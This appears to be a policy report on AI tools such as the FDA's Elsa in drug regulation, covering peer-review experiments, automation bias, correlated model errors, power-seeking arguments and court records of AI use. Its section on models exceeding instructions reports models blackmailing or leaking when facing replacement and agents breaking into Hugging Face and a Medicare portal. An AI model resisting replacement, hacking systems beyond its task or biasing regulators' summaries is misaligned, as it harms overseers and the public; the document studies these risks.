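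In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool on a randomly selected half of about 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The tool could post private comments on a review an hour after the reviewer submitted it, such as a request to make a vague criticism specific or a pointer to a passage that answered a question. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time.

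Neither average scores nor acceptance rates differed significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers for which at least one review had been selected and 30.8 percent of the others. About a third of the papers were in the control group, so a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points. An effect as large as the one Latona and colleagues estimated is therefore possible. But the tool had little opportunity to change a verdict, because it commented only after the reviewer had given a score and was not designed to suggest new criticisms.

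*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which varied the rules on AI use. It was run with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received more than 24,000 papers in 2026. One policy banned reviewers from using LLMs. The other let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the conference randomly moved 10 percent to the ban.

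It accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the papers under the permissive policy. Average scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, were 3.31 and 3.32. Because many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment tests the policy more directly than it tests AI use. A commercial detector classified 58.8 percent of sampled reviews of papers moved to the ban as written by people, compared with 37.0 percent under the permissive policy. Each paper had about 3.8 reviews, so the permissive policy added less than one review with AI text per paper:

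(0.588 − 0.370) × 3.8 ≈ 0.8

If each of those reviews raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate under the permissive policy should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a rough 95 percent interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher. This is fairly good evidence that polishing text and getting help with reading do not raise acceptance by 3.1 points. The experiment is weaker evidence about reviewers who let an LLM judge the paper, because some did so under both policies and the detector makes mistakes.

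The permissive policy made reviews about 7 percent longer, and the senior scientists overseeing the reviews rated them slightly higher. Controlling for length removed half of that advantage. In an earlier experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful. A team leader at the FDA could likewise mistake a longer AI-assisted section for a more thorough one.

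### Leniency towards weak papers

An average effect near zero can hide a larger one on weak papers, where it matters most. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to detect LLM text. LLM-assisted reviews scored the weakest ICLR papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, on a scale from 1 to 10, but the gap disappeared on good papers.

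The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how good human reviewers thought the paper was. Its scores for human-written papers at ICLR 2025 were 1.6 points above the human average, whereas people who used an LLM scored such papers only about 0.24 points higher in the 2024 and 2025 data. Those people may have corrected the model's leniency, or may have used the model only to write up a judgement they had already made. A reviewer that rates everything as fairly good would be of little use to a regulator, whose work is mostly telling adequate evidence from inadequate.

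*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found similar inflation with newer models at ICLR 2026. A GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI scores were also worse at predicting which papers the conference accepted, though this comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped determine the decisions.

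The closest parallel to the FDA official who signs a decision is the area chair, a senior scientist who reads the reviews of a paper and recommends whether to accept it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of LLM use in up to 49 percent of area chairs' reports at ICLR 2025. Given the same review scores, papers with LLM-assisted reports were more likely to be accepted. The difference was 0.214 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an even chance of acceptance to about 55 percent:

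e^0.214 / (1 + e^0.214) ≈ 0.55

The area chairs were probably not just following the model. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same reviews and asked for a decision, it accepted 19 percent of the papers, while 47 percent were actually accepted. Area chairs may also decide first, then use an LLM more often when writing up acceptances. The finding is a reason to investigate whether an AI summary would make a signing official more likely to approve, but it doesn't show that it would.

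Another conference, AAAI-26, openly gave reviewers an AI opinion. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that each of 22,977 papers received one labelled AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human ones. In a voluntary survey, 13.8 percent of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 55.6 percent said it had not. More may have changed their evaluation than said so, because people don't always notice what has influenced them. There was no comparison group to check their answers against.

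The same survey suggests that a changed evaluation is often an improvement. About 47 percent of the committee members said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to spot, although 49 percent said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Human reviewers also miss a lot without AI help. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper.

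### Do LLMs prefer machine-written text?

Companies can use LLMs to write the applications that agencies read with LLMs. If an agency's model rates model-written text higher, a company could gain an advantage without improving its evidence.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had LLMs choose between two descriptions of a product or research paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the machine-written version. Because that version might have been clearer, the researchers also collected human choices for comparison. They interpret the results as a possible bias against human authors.

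*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the data from that experiment. The models preferred machine-written text in general and showed no detectable extra preference for their own, which suggests that a company could benefit from the bias without using the same model as the agency. If that holds for newer models, switching Elsa from Claude to Gemini would not have removed the bias. But other researchers have found that LLMs rate their own text more highly, and GPT-4.1 endorsed its own adverse-event codes more often than Claude did when both acted as judges.

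The preference is much harder to find when models or their users judge whole papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, LLM-assisted reviews favored LLM-assisted papers by about 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant. Across all papers the gap was 0.38 points, with LLM-assisted reviews raising scores by 0.63 for LLM-assisted papers and 0.25 for human ones. That gap was larger because LLM-assisted papers were more common among the weak submissions, which LLM-assisted reviews score generously whether or not an LLM helped write them.

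*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower average scores than human-written ones. The platform's developers take this as a sign that the reviewers don't systematically favour machine writing. This is weak evidence, because reviewers who favoured machine writing would still score the AI papers lower if those papers were sufficiently worse.

A better test keeps the content the same and changes only the wording. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* had software rewrite papers without improving the science. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores. Researchers have also swayed AI reviewers with text hidden in documents.

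A preference for polished prose should matter little when Elsa copies a laboratory value from a table, but it could matter a lot if a reviewer asked which explanation of the third patient's liver injury was more convincing. The sponsor might have written three polished pages blaming a herbal remedy, while the hospital doctor who suspected the tablet wrote only a hurried note. The agency could test Elsa for this preference by having someone rewrite the doctor's note in the sponsor's style, without changing the facts, and asking the question again.

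### Remedies and how well they work

Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's protects a reviewer partly, by giving them something to compare with the AI's answer. Every doctor who used CORA had already committed to an answer, yet they gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which they had been right at first and CORA was wrong. They might have done worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but no group in the experiment did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own assessment, so doctors who judge first still seem to benefit from the advice.

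If drug reviewers made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, they would lose much of the time that AI is supposed to save. A medical reviewer who reads the liver data before opening Elsa's summary gets a second opinion but still does all of the reading. An agency could have reviewers judge first only on the few questions likely to decide an application, and let them start from the AI's answer on the rest.

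Training alone looks less promising as a remedy. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores considerably. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

Explanations from the AI don't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* reports that when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased AI recommendations, visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another study, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

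Telling doctors when to be suspicious of AI advice produced better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. To help doctors decide which answers to check, the researchers told one group how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and marked each recommendation with a score and a traffic-light colour. Both were based on the average of ratings from three LLMs from different developers.

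The doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors. The researchers tested both parts of the warning together, so they can't tell which one helped. The method may also work less well outside the experiment, because other LLMs may easily spot an error that a researcher inserted but could share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself. A green light on a wrong answer might then make a reviewer even less likely to check it.

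Limiting AI to certain tasks is closest to the FDA's approach, since the agency says Elsa does not determine outcomes. ICML's permissive policy similarly let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper but not to judge it. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 36.5 percent of reviewers under that policy admitted at least one prohibited use, and 22.5 percent of those banned from using LLMs admitted using one anyway. They often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. FDA reviewers could have the same difficulty, because asking Elsa to summarise the liver findings is nearly the same request as asking it which of them matter.

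## Why an AI system might gain from influencing a regulator

In the experiments on doctors and paper reviewers, bad advice usually affected one judgement at a time. But when an agency gives all its staff the same LLM, a fault in the model can influence every review without anyone intending it. A more speculative argument is that an AI system pursuing its own aim, such as curing a disease, could make more progress by influencing the agency that approves cures.

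### Errors that every reviewer shares

People overlook different things. One reviewer skims laboratory tables, another knows little about liver disease, and a supervisor often catches what either of them missed. Say that a reviewer misses an important finding in 10 percent of applications, and that the supervisor would miss the same finding 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons:

Chance that both miss it = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

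If both of them rely on the same LLM, and its summaries leave out the finding in 10 percent of applications, the supervisor will miss the same findings as long as the LLM leaves them out again when the supervisor asks. The table assumes 70 applications a year, about the number the FDA receives for novel products, with one important finding in each.

| How the supervisor checks | Chance that both miss the finding | Findings missed in 70 applications |
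|---|---|---|
| Reads the data independently | 1 percent | 0.7 |
| Asks the same model half the time | 5.5 percent | 3.9 |
| Always asks the same model | 10 percent | 7 |

The last row is the worst case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, describes errors as "perfectly correlated" when several institutions use the same model. But an LLM's answer depends on the wording of the request and can change from one run to the next. A supervisor who asked a different question might find the third liver patient. Asking again would not help, though, if the search software could not read the scanned page with that patient's blood values.

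A second model from another company would catch more, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. An agency that investigated only the questions on which two models disagreed would therefore catch about 40 percent of those that both got wrong, instead of 67 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so buying better models may not make their mistakes more independent.

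How worrying the 60 percent figure is depends on what it is compared with. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding what independent answers would look like. If a question has one tempting wrong option, two well-informed people may both choose it, so random guessing is too low a baseline. For a regulator, the useful comparison would be how often two human reviewers make the same mistake, which the leaderboard data cannot show.

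Sharing a model among several agencies raises a related problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan studied employers who use the same algorithm to rank job applicants. They showed that the employers' decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement, because all of them pass over the same good candidates. They also stress that this does not always happen.

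Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using real CVs, in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Even when 20 employers used randomly chosen LLMs, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the shared rejections were mistakes.

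Companies and patients get a second opinion when more than one agency reviews a drug. If the FDA rejects the diabetes tablet because its model misread a table, European assessors may read the table correctly. That protection would weaken if both agencies used the same model. At present they appear to use models from different companies.

A shared error is at least easier to correct than scattered human ones. Once the agency finds it, staff can fix it for everyone and recheck every earlier review that relied on the tool, if they know which ones those were.

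### Depending on a supplier

When a supplier updates its model, all the reviews in progress can change at once. For example, a new version might write shorter summaries and tend to drop any event that affected fewer than four patients. Safety summaries across the agency would then omit a group of three liver cases. A tablet assessed after the update would lack a warning carried by a rival that the agency had assessed a month earlier, although the evidence was the same. The agency can keep using a fixed version and test the next one before switching, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

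An agency can also lose a supplier, as the FDA lost Anthropic for reasons unrelated to medicines. The FDA could fall back on Gemini, but an agency with a single supplier would have had a harder time, especially if it had cut staff because it expected the tool to do part of their work.

Some suppliers also have interests in medicine. Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. If Isomorphic applies to the FDA for approval of a drug, reviewers could read the application with a model from Google, its sister company. No public evidence suggests that any supplier has tuned a model to favour its own products, and a supplier that tried would risk losing all its government business. But the FDA restricts its employees' shareholdings in drug companies without requiring proof of bias, and the same caution would apply to a model.

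### The argument from goals

None of these risks requires an AI system to have an aim. The more speculative argument does, and it runs in four steps:

1. An AI system pursues an open-ended medical aim, such as curing Alzheimer's disease.
2. Approval limits progress towards that aim.
3. Influence over approval therefore has instrumental value for the system, which means that it is worth having as a means to the aim.
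4. A system that regulators use in their reviews has access to that influence.

If all four conditions hold, the system has a reason to bias what reviewers read. Here, "pursues" means only that the system tends to choose whatever brings the aim closer, and does not imply feelings.

The third step draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) groups most of these intermediate goals as forms of power.

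Russell also gave a medical example in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system has given every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them. Influencing a drug agency would be a far milder step towards the same aim.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks such arguments make an unsupported inference. In his definition, Bostrom infers from the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a system that aims to cure Alzheimer's disease might also give weight to honesty or to the reviewer's instructions.

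Thorstad's other main objection is weaker here. He is answering people who fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and he points out that seeking some power is very different from seeking that much. Biasing a safety summary takes much less power, so the argument about regulators can hold even if the argument about catastrophe fails.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. In simplified form, suppose that an agent can end up in one of four states. One choice leads to a single state and the other keeps the remaining three within reach. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each state is equally likely to be its favourite:

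Chance that keeping options open is best = 3/4

An AI system that is switched off can reach no other state, so most goals it could have favour avoiding shutdown. Influencing a regulator might likewise leave the system more options than accepting the regulator's decisions.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts states. If ten nearly identical states in which the agent sits idle replace the single "off" state, the same reasoning makes idleness the more likely choice. He adds that a real system has particular goals, and that counting all the goals it might have had does not show what it will do.

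Tarsney is more sympathetic. He proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a precise sense, but also that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He expects the idea to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and a tool that drafts liver summaries has no such chance.

Which way the system would push depends largely on how exactly its developers specified its aim. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, which matters a good deal for a medical aim. A system that really aimed at cures might want stricter trials and more careful reviews, because an approved drug that doesn't work cures nobody. A system that counted only the effective drugs reaching patients would prefer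 a looser standard of proof, however many ineffective drugs also got through.

### How well the steps fit today's tools

Elsa fits the first step poorly. No public FDA document gives it a medical goal, and when staff ask it to summarise liver events, its task ends with the summary. An LLM without stored memory retains nothing from earlier conversations, so it cannot carry a plan from one application to the next. Some agencies also limit what staff may use AI for. Australia's health department restricts tools such as Microsoft's Copilot to approved uses listed in a register, according to a copy of its AI statement published by ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University.

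A model that works in short sessions, with no memory between them, cannot carry out a long-term plan, but it can still have a consistent bias. If training has left it slightly inclined to describe new treatments favourably, that inclination will show up across a thousand separate conversations. The effect on the agency could resemble that of a long, deliberate campaign, even though the model had no aim. Each reviewer would see only a few summaries, all defensible.

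The second step is partly true. A drug cannot reach ordinary patients without approval, but the trials take far longer than the review. A system trying to cure a disease quickly would therefore gain more from changing what evidence the agency asks for than from speeding up a single review, so tools that help draft guidance deserve at least as much attention as those that summarise applications.

Access, the fourth step, is the easiest to establish. Agencies usually answer the concern by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says that the agency, which pays the country's health benefits, does not use AI to process claims and leaves final decisions to humans. Such a rule denies the software formal authority, but the software can still shape what the person reads, and in the experiments on doctors,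 participants often accepted wrong advice.

### Models that went beyond their instructions

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that even an ordinary task can lead an AI system to some of the behaviour that worries people. This gives some support to the first step, which has seemed the weakest because nobody has given a review tool an open-ended aim.

Thorstad defends current models with a small test. He told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o could recognise the problem when someone pointed it out, but a model's answer to a question about its conduct is weak evidence of what it will do while working on a task.

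In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which it placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies and gave them access to email. Some models blackmailed an executive or leaked documents when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had been given. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

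In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). According to an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, the danger built up as the agent found a weakness, obtained credentials and moved through several systems in pursuit of its assigned goal. The expert concluded that a single output or test score cannot capture this kind of risk, and that a system may behave very differently with other tools or more time.

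In June 2026 OpenAI used an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal where Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance programme.

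The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records or deleted data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers.

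The agent had a bounded research task and no reported medical aim. It broke in because access to the files was useful for the task. This instrumental reasoning on a small scale suggests that the argument from goals applies even to systems that aren't set on curing a disease. For example, a reviewer's request to "find everything on this drug's liver safety" might lead an agent to open a rival sponsor's files.

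But the agent in the incident was looking for information, not trying to influence a decision. Nothing published so far indicates that it altered any statistics. Elsa is also not connected to the internet, according to the FDA.

The delay in reporting may be the more practical lesson for regulators. OpenAI's security team went back over billions of runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, but it did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion in nearly twelve weeks. Its rule about human decisions did not apply, because it covers the AI the agency uses, not someone else's agent.

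OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report them and create an AI safety regulator. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies.

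Outsiders may also find it harder to learn why a model acted as it did. Developers often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Fortune reports that OpenAI's own tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much this text can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

### Agents, memory and a model on both sides

The FDA has offered its staff tools for building agents since December 2025. An agent that carries out a whole safety analysis makes dozens of small choices about which tables to open and which patients to exclude. Any leaning the agent has can affect the result at each of these choices, and the reviewer is less likely to check any one of them.

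Persistent memory would remove the protection that short sessions give. An agent might note during one review that a herbal remedy explained the raised liver enzymes, then apply that conclusion to the next five drugs in the class. This would be useful if the conclusion were right, but if it were wrong, the agent would be repeating one mistake as a policy that nobody approved. Memory would also, in principle, let a system pursue an aim over months.

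Some people fear that such a system would resist having its aim corrected, because it would then no longer serve the old one. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a regulator has less reason to expect an agent to resist being corrected or replaced, although a badly trained system might still resist for other reasons.

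A different problem arises if the sponsor and the regulator use the same family of models. If the sponsor's model helps write the safety section and has a blind spot, the regulator's model would probably have the same blind spot when checking it, even if the two never communicate. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models because the judges share some of those models' mistakes, and that the effect is especially strong when both models come from the same company.

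A sponsor could also rehearse. Suppose a company has an LLM write 20 versions of the tablet's safety section, summarises each with the regulator's model, and files the version with the cleanest summary. If each version has a 10 percent chance of producing a summary that omits the third liver patient, then:

Chance that at least one summary omits the patient = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Every version could be accurate, and the company might believe it was only choosing the clearest one, but it would still have selected a version that benefits from the regulator's blind spot. Sponsors would find it harder to rehearse if the regulator used a model they couldn't test against, though this would offer only partial protection if that model made similar errors to one they could test against.

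### Better evidence, lobbying and capture

Influencing a regulator can be legitimate. An agent that finds the third patient with liver problems changes the decision, which is why the regulator uses it. One test is whether the reviewer would still accept the influence after seeing everything the system saw, including what it left out. A newly discovered laboratory result would pass, but a summary that mentions only the two milder cases would fail, even if every sentence in it is true.

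Companies have tried to influence drug regulators for as long as those regulators have existed, mostly by legal means. They negotiate the FDA's goal dates for reviews, pay the fees that fund those reviews, and hire former officials. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture.

Sometimes the influence concerns only a few words. When the FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995, the label stated that the tablet's slow absorption "is believed to reduce" its potential for abuse. Purdue, the manufacturer, had no clinical trial showing this, but its sales staff used the statement for years. The FDA official who oversaw the medical review later took a job at Purdue, though this does not prove that the prospect of a job had swayed him. The agency removed the sentence in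 2001, and a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the drug.

Close cooperation can weaken a regulator's independence from a company even without a job offer. In 2020, the FDA and Biogen prepared a joint briefing document for a meeting of outside experts on Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. The experts found the evidence of benefit unconvincing, but the FDA approved the drug the following year. Congressional investigators later criticised the agency's unusual collaboration with Biogen.

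An AI system lacks some of the usual means of influencing a regulator, since it can't offer anyone a job and reviewers have no career reason to please it. Its influence would be closest to the kind of capture in which an agency depends on someone else for its information. Reviewers read a sponsor's application skeptically because they know it is advocacy, but they are less likely to be as skeptical of their own agency's tool. A tool like Elsa can also take part in every review, while a lobbyist can meet only so many officials.

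In another respect, the tool is easier to police than a lobbyist, because an agency can repeat the same interaction and change only the company. It can give a model the same application a thousand times under different company names and count how often the summary changes. This would reveal ordinary bias, but it would fail if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

### Losing the ability to disagree

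People could also lose influence over a regulator even if its AI systems have no hidden aims and work properly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. As AI takes over more of the work, that need weakens, and people can lose influence through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Losing expertise is one way this could happen in a drug agency. Reviewers learn to judge evidence by reading a great deal of it. If software does the reading, the next generation of supervisors may sign reviews they could not have written and do not know how to question.

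If an agency replaces 10 percent of its staff each year and newcomers learn the job mainly through an AI tool, the share of staff who trained without it falls to about a third in ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

There is some early evidence that doctors lose skill after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from weighing the evidence on a drug.

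Sceptics of the wider argument reply that AI that faithfully serves its users would help them notice what they were losing. A commissioner could ask it which kinds of analysis employees can no longer do unaided, and arrange training. That works only if someone asks and has the budget to act on the answer. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage such efforts, because organisations that keep people doing the work will be slower and more expensive.

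A drug agency is more sheltered than a company in this respect, because no rival can take over its legal role and the law assigns approval to officials. But it faces goal dates and staff cuts, which can have much the same effect. The FDA's 2025 layoffs removed more experience in a few months than Elsa could have eroded in that time.

Some lost skills don't matter. Statisticians no longer calculate by hand, and drug reviews are no worse for it, because the software is reliable and easy to check. A skill is worth keeping when people need it to catch the tool's mistakes. An agency could have its reviewers complete one application in ten without AI, much as airline pilots practise flying manually. If AI cuts the work on the other nine by 40 percent, the overall saving is still 36 percent, and the agency can regularly compare reviews done with and without the tool.

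## Whether AI's part in a decision can be seen and challenged

Outsiders who think an AI tool led the FDA to a wrong decision have to challenge the decision itself. They usually do this under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets federal courts overturn agency actions. The law's tests do not mention AI, and The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out that legal scholars have applied them on the assumption that the decision-makers are human.

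### Authority, reasons and a record

A valid decision has to come from an official with the legal authority to make it, such as the FDA director who signs an approval. Elsa cannot hold that authority. But a director who signs after reading only an AI summary has still formally made the decision. Since a 1941 Supreme Court ruling, judges have generally refused to question officials about how they decided unless there are strong signs of bad faith.

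The agency must also give adequate reasons, because a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, list errors that the Supreme Court puts in this category, including ignoring an important aspect of the problem and giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If Elsa's summary left out the third liver patient and the FDA approved the diabetes tablet without considering that case, a court could find that the agency had ignored something important, whether a person or an LLM made the omission. But judges defer heavily to the FDA on scientific questions, so one missing patient might not be enough to overturn the approval.

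The court judges the decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. For the tablet, that would include the application, the staff reviews and the inspection reports.

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that an agency relying on an LLM must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They base this on older cases in which courts required agencies to defend the assumptions behind their mathematical models. They also cite a warning from the federal appeals court in Washington that officials who depend on "severely skewed staff summaries" may fail in their duty to consider public comments. A director who relied on a skewed AI summary of an action package would be in a similar position. But Ascher and Lewis are writing about agencies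 that let an LLM write rules and barely check the result. They leave open how far these duties apply to more modest uses, like most of those the FDA describes.

An LLM also generally can't explain how it arrived at an answer, as noted in a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. This matters less if the reviewer can support the conclusion from the data. If a reviewer confirms in the laboratory tables that three patients had signs of serious liver injury, nobody needs to know how Elsa found them. It matters more when the output is a judgement, such as a ranking of factories by risk. According to an earlier post on the blog, a chatbot's answers could not by themselves justify a stricter limit on ozone pollution, because the agency would still have to build a thorough record of its own.

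### Prompts as evidence in court

Two disputes over research grants, neither involving a drug, have tested whether a court can make an agency produce records of its AI use. In the first, states and researchers sued over grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had terminated, and asked for records of any AI use in the terminations. Judge Young (2025), in *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*, granted that request on 12 June but denied, for the time being, a request for the documents' metadata.

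The order gives no reasons for its decision on AI. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Production* (2025), filed the next day, an NIH official referred to the "alleged use of AI" and said that the government was still working to comply. The order shows that a judge can treat AI use as part of the record, but it does not show that NIH used AI. The early appeal dealt with other issues, such as whether the case was really a contract dispute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Kennedy*.

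The second case produced much more evidence. In 2025 two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It flagged a grant for a whaling museum, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*.

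In *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the government tried to withhold some of its documents. In February 2026 the court rejected its privilege claims over the 96 still in dispute, many of them duplicates. According to the law firm Sidley, the final ruling in May drew extensively on the ChatGPT prompts and outputs to reconstruct what had happened. The judge found that the employees did not understand how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" and had given it too little guidance to avoid obvious errors.

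The government lost mainly for reasons other than its use of AI. The judge held that the cancellations violated the First and Fifth Amendments (PBS News, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She also found that DOGE had effectively controlled the decisions, although Congress had given it no power over them (Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*). An official with authority over the decision normally signs an FDA approval, which also rests on months of other work. The case is therefore stronger evidence that prompts can come up in court than that a court would overturn a drug decision because of them.

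An FDA lawyer would probably argue that a reviewer's conversation with Elsa is deliberative. Agencies can usually keep advice and opinions given before a decision confidential, so that staff can speak frankly. The appeals court in Washington held in 2019 that such documents are not part of the administrative record, and that an agency doesn't have to list them unless there are signs of bad faith. The question is less settled in other courts. *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials* calls it "hotly debated". The plaintiffs in *Somerville Public Schools v. Trump*, a dispute over layoffs at the Education Department, asked for a fuller record and a list of withheld documents.

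Some uses of Elsa fit the deliberative category better than others. If a reviewer asks it to criticise a draft argument, the exchange resembles a conversation with a colleague. But a table of liver cases that Elsa produces and the reviewer relies on looks more like evidence that was before the agency.

### What the agency has to keep

A court can order an agency to produce only what still exists. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives sent agencies a memo on AI and federal records, according to Government Executive (2026). The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer becomes one depends on what staff do with it, such as sharing it, saving it in an agency system or relying on it in a decision.

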